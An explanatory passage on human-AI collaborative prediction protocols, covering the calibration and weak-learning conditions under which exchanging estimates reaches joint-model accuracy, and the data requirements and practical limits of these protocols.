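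Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, add two conditions under which the exchange does pool information. Each party has a class of models it could fit to its own data, such as linear formulas of limited size. The first condition is that, among cases with the same pair of successive predictions, no model in a party's class would have done better than the party's own prediction. The second, called weak learning, is that whenever a model from a class using both parties' data beats a constant prediction, some model using only one party's data also beats that constant prediction, even if only slightly.

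Under these conditions, the exchange reaches a round in which neither party can use its own data to improve the predictions within any group of cases that received the same prediction. Weak learning then implies that no joint model can do so either. The predictions in that round are therefore as accurate as the best joint model's, although neither party sees the other's data.

Linear formulas satisfy weak learning, because a weighted sum of both parties' data can covary with the outcome only if at least one party's part of the sum does. In the drug example, no linear formula predicts the reaction, so the guarantee holds but is worthless. The method also yields a result for parties who share a correct prior and update perfectly. Whatever that prior is, when they agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear formula on their combined data.

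The condition on the model is easy to meet, because Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated without changing its first predictions. The algorithm works on any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent chooses, so nobody has to know the model's accuracy in advance or assume that it stays the same.

The requirement on the human is harder to meet. In every round where the person answers (the second, the fourth and so on), their estimates must be right on average, given the model's last number. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment probably would not have met this requirement. In the earlier illustration, an AI estimate based on the same evidence moved a radiologist from 20% to 32%, although the right answer was still 20%. Across many such cases, the radiologist's estimate of 32% would be too high on average, which violates the requirement.

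A program could correct the human's predictions before they enter the exchange, by recording how often the event happened after each pair of human and model predictions. If the human and the model each use ten levels of probability, there are 100 pairs in every round. Estimating the frequency for each pair with a standard error of at most 10 percentage points takes up to 25 cases, or up to 2,500 per round if the cases are spread evenly across pairs. Collina and colleagues' general guarantee requires far more cases. The number grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for a tolerance of 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, before multiplying by a constant.

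An organisation with that many recorded outcomes could usually estimate a good combining rule directly. The protocols are more useful when it cannot, either because the relationship between human, AI and outcome keeps changing or because a doctor's impression of a patient cannot be turned into data for a statistical model. Both papers prove theorems without testing the exchange with people, so it is unclear how nearly a trained professional with regular feedback could meet the requirement.
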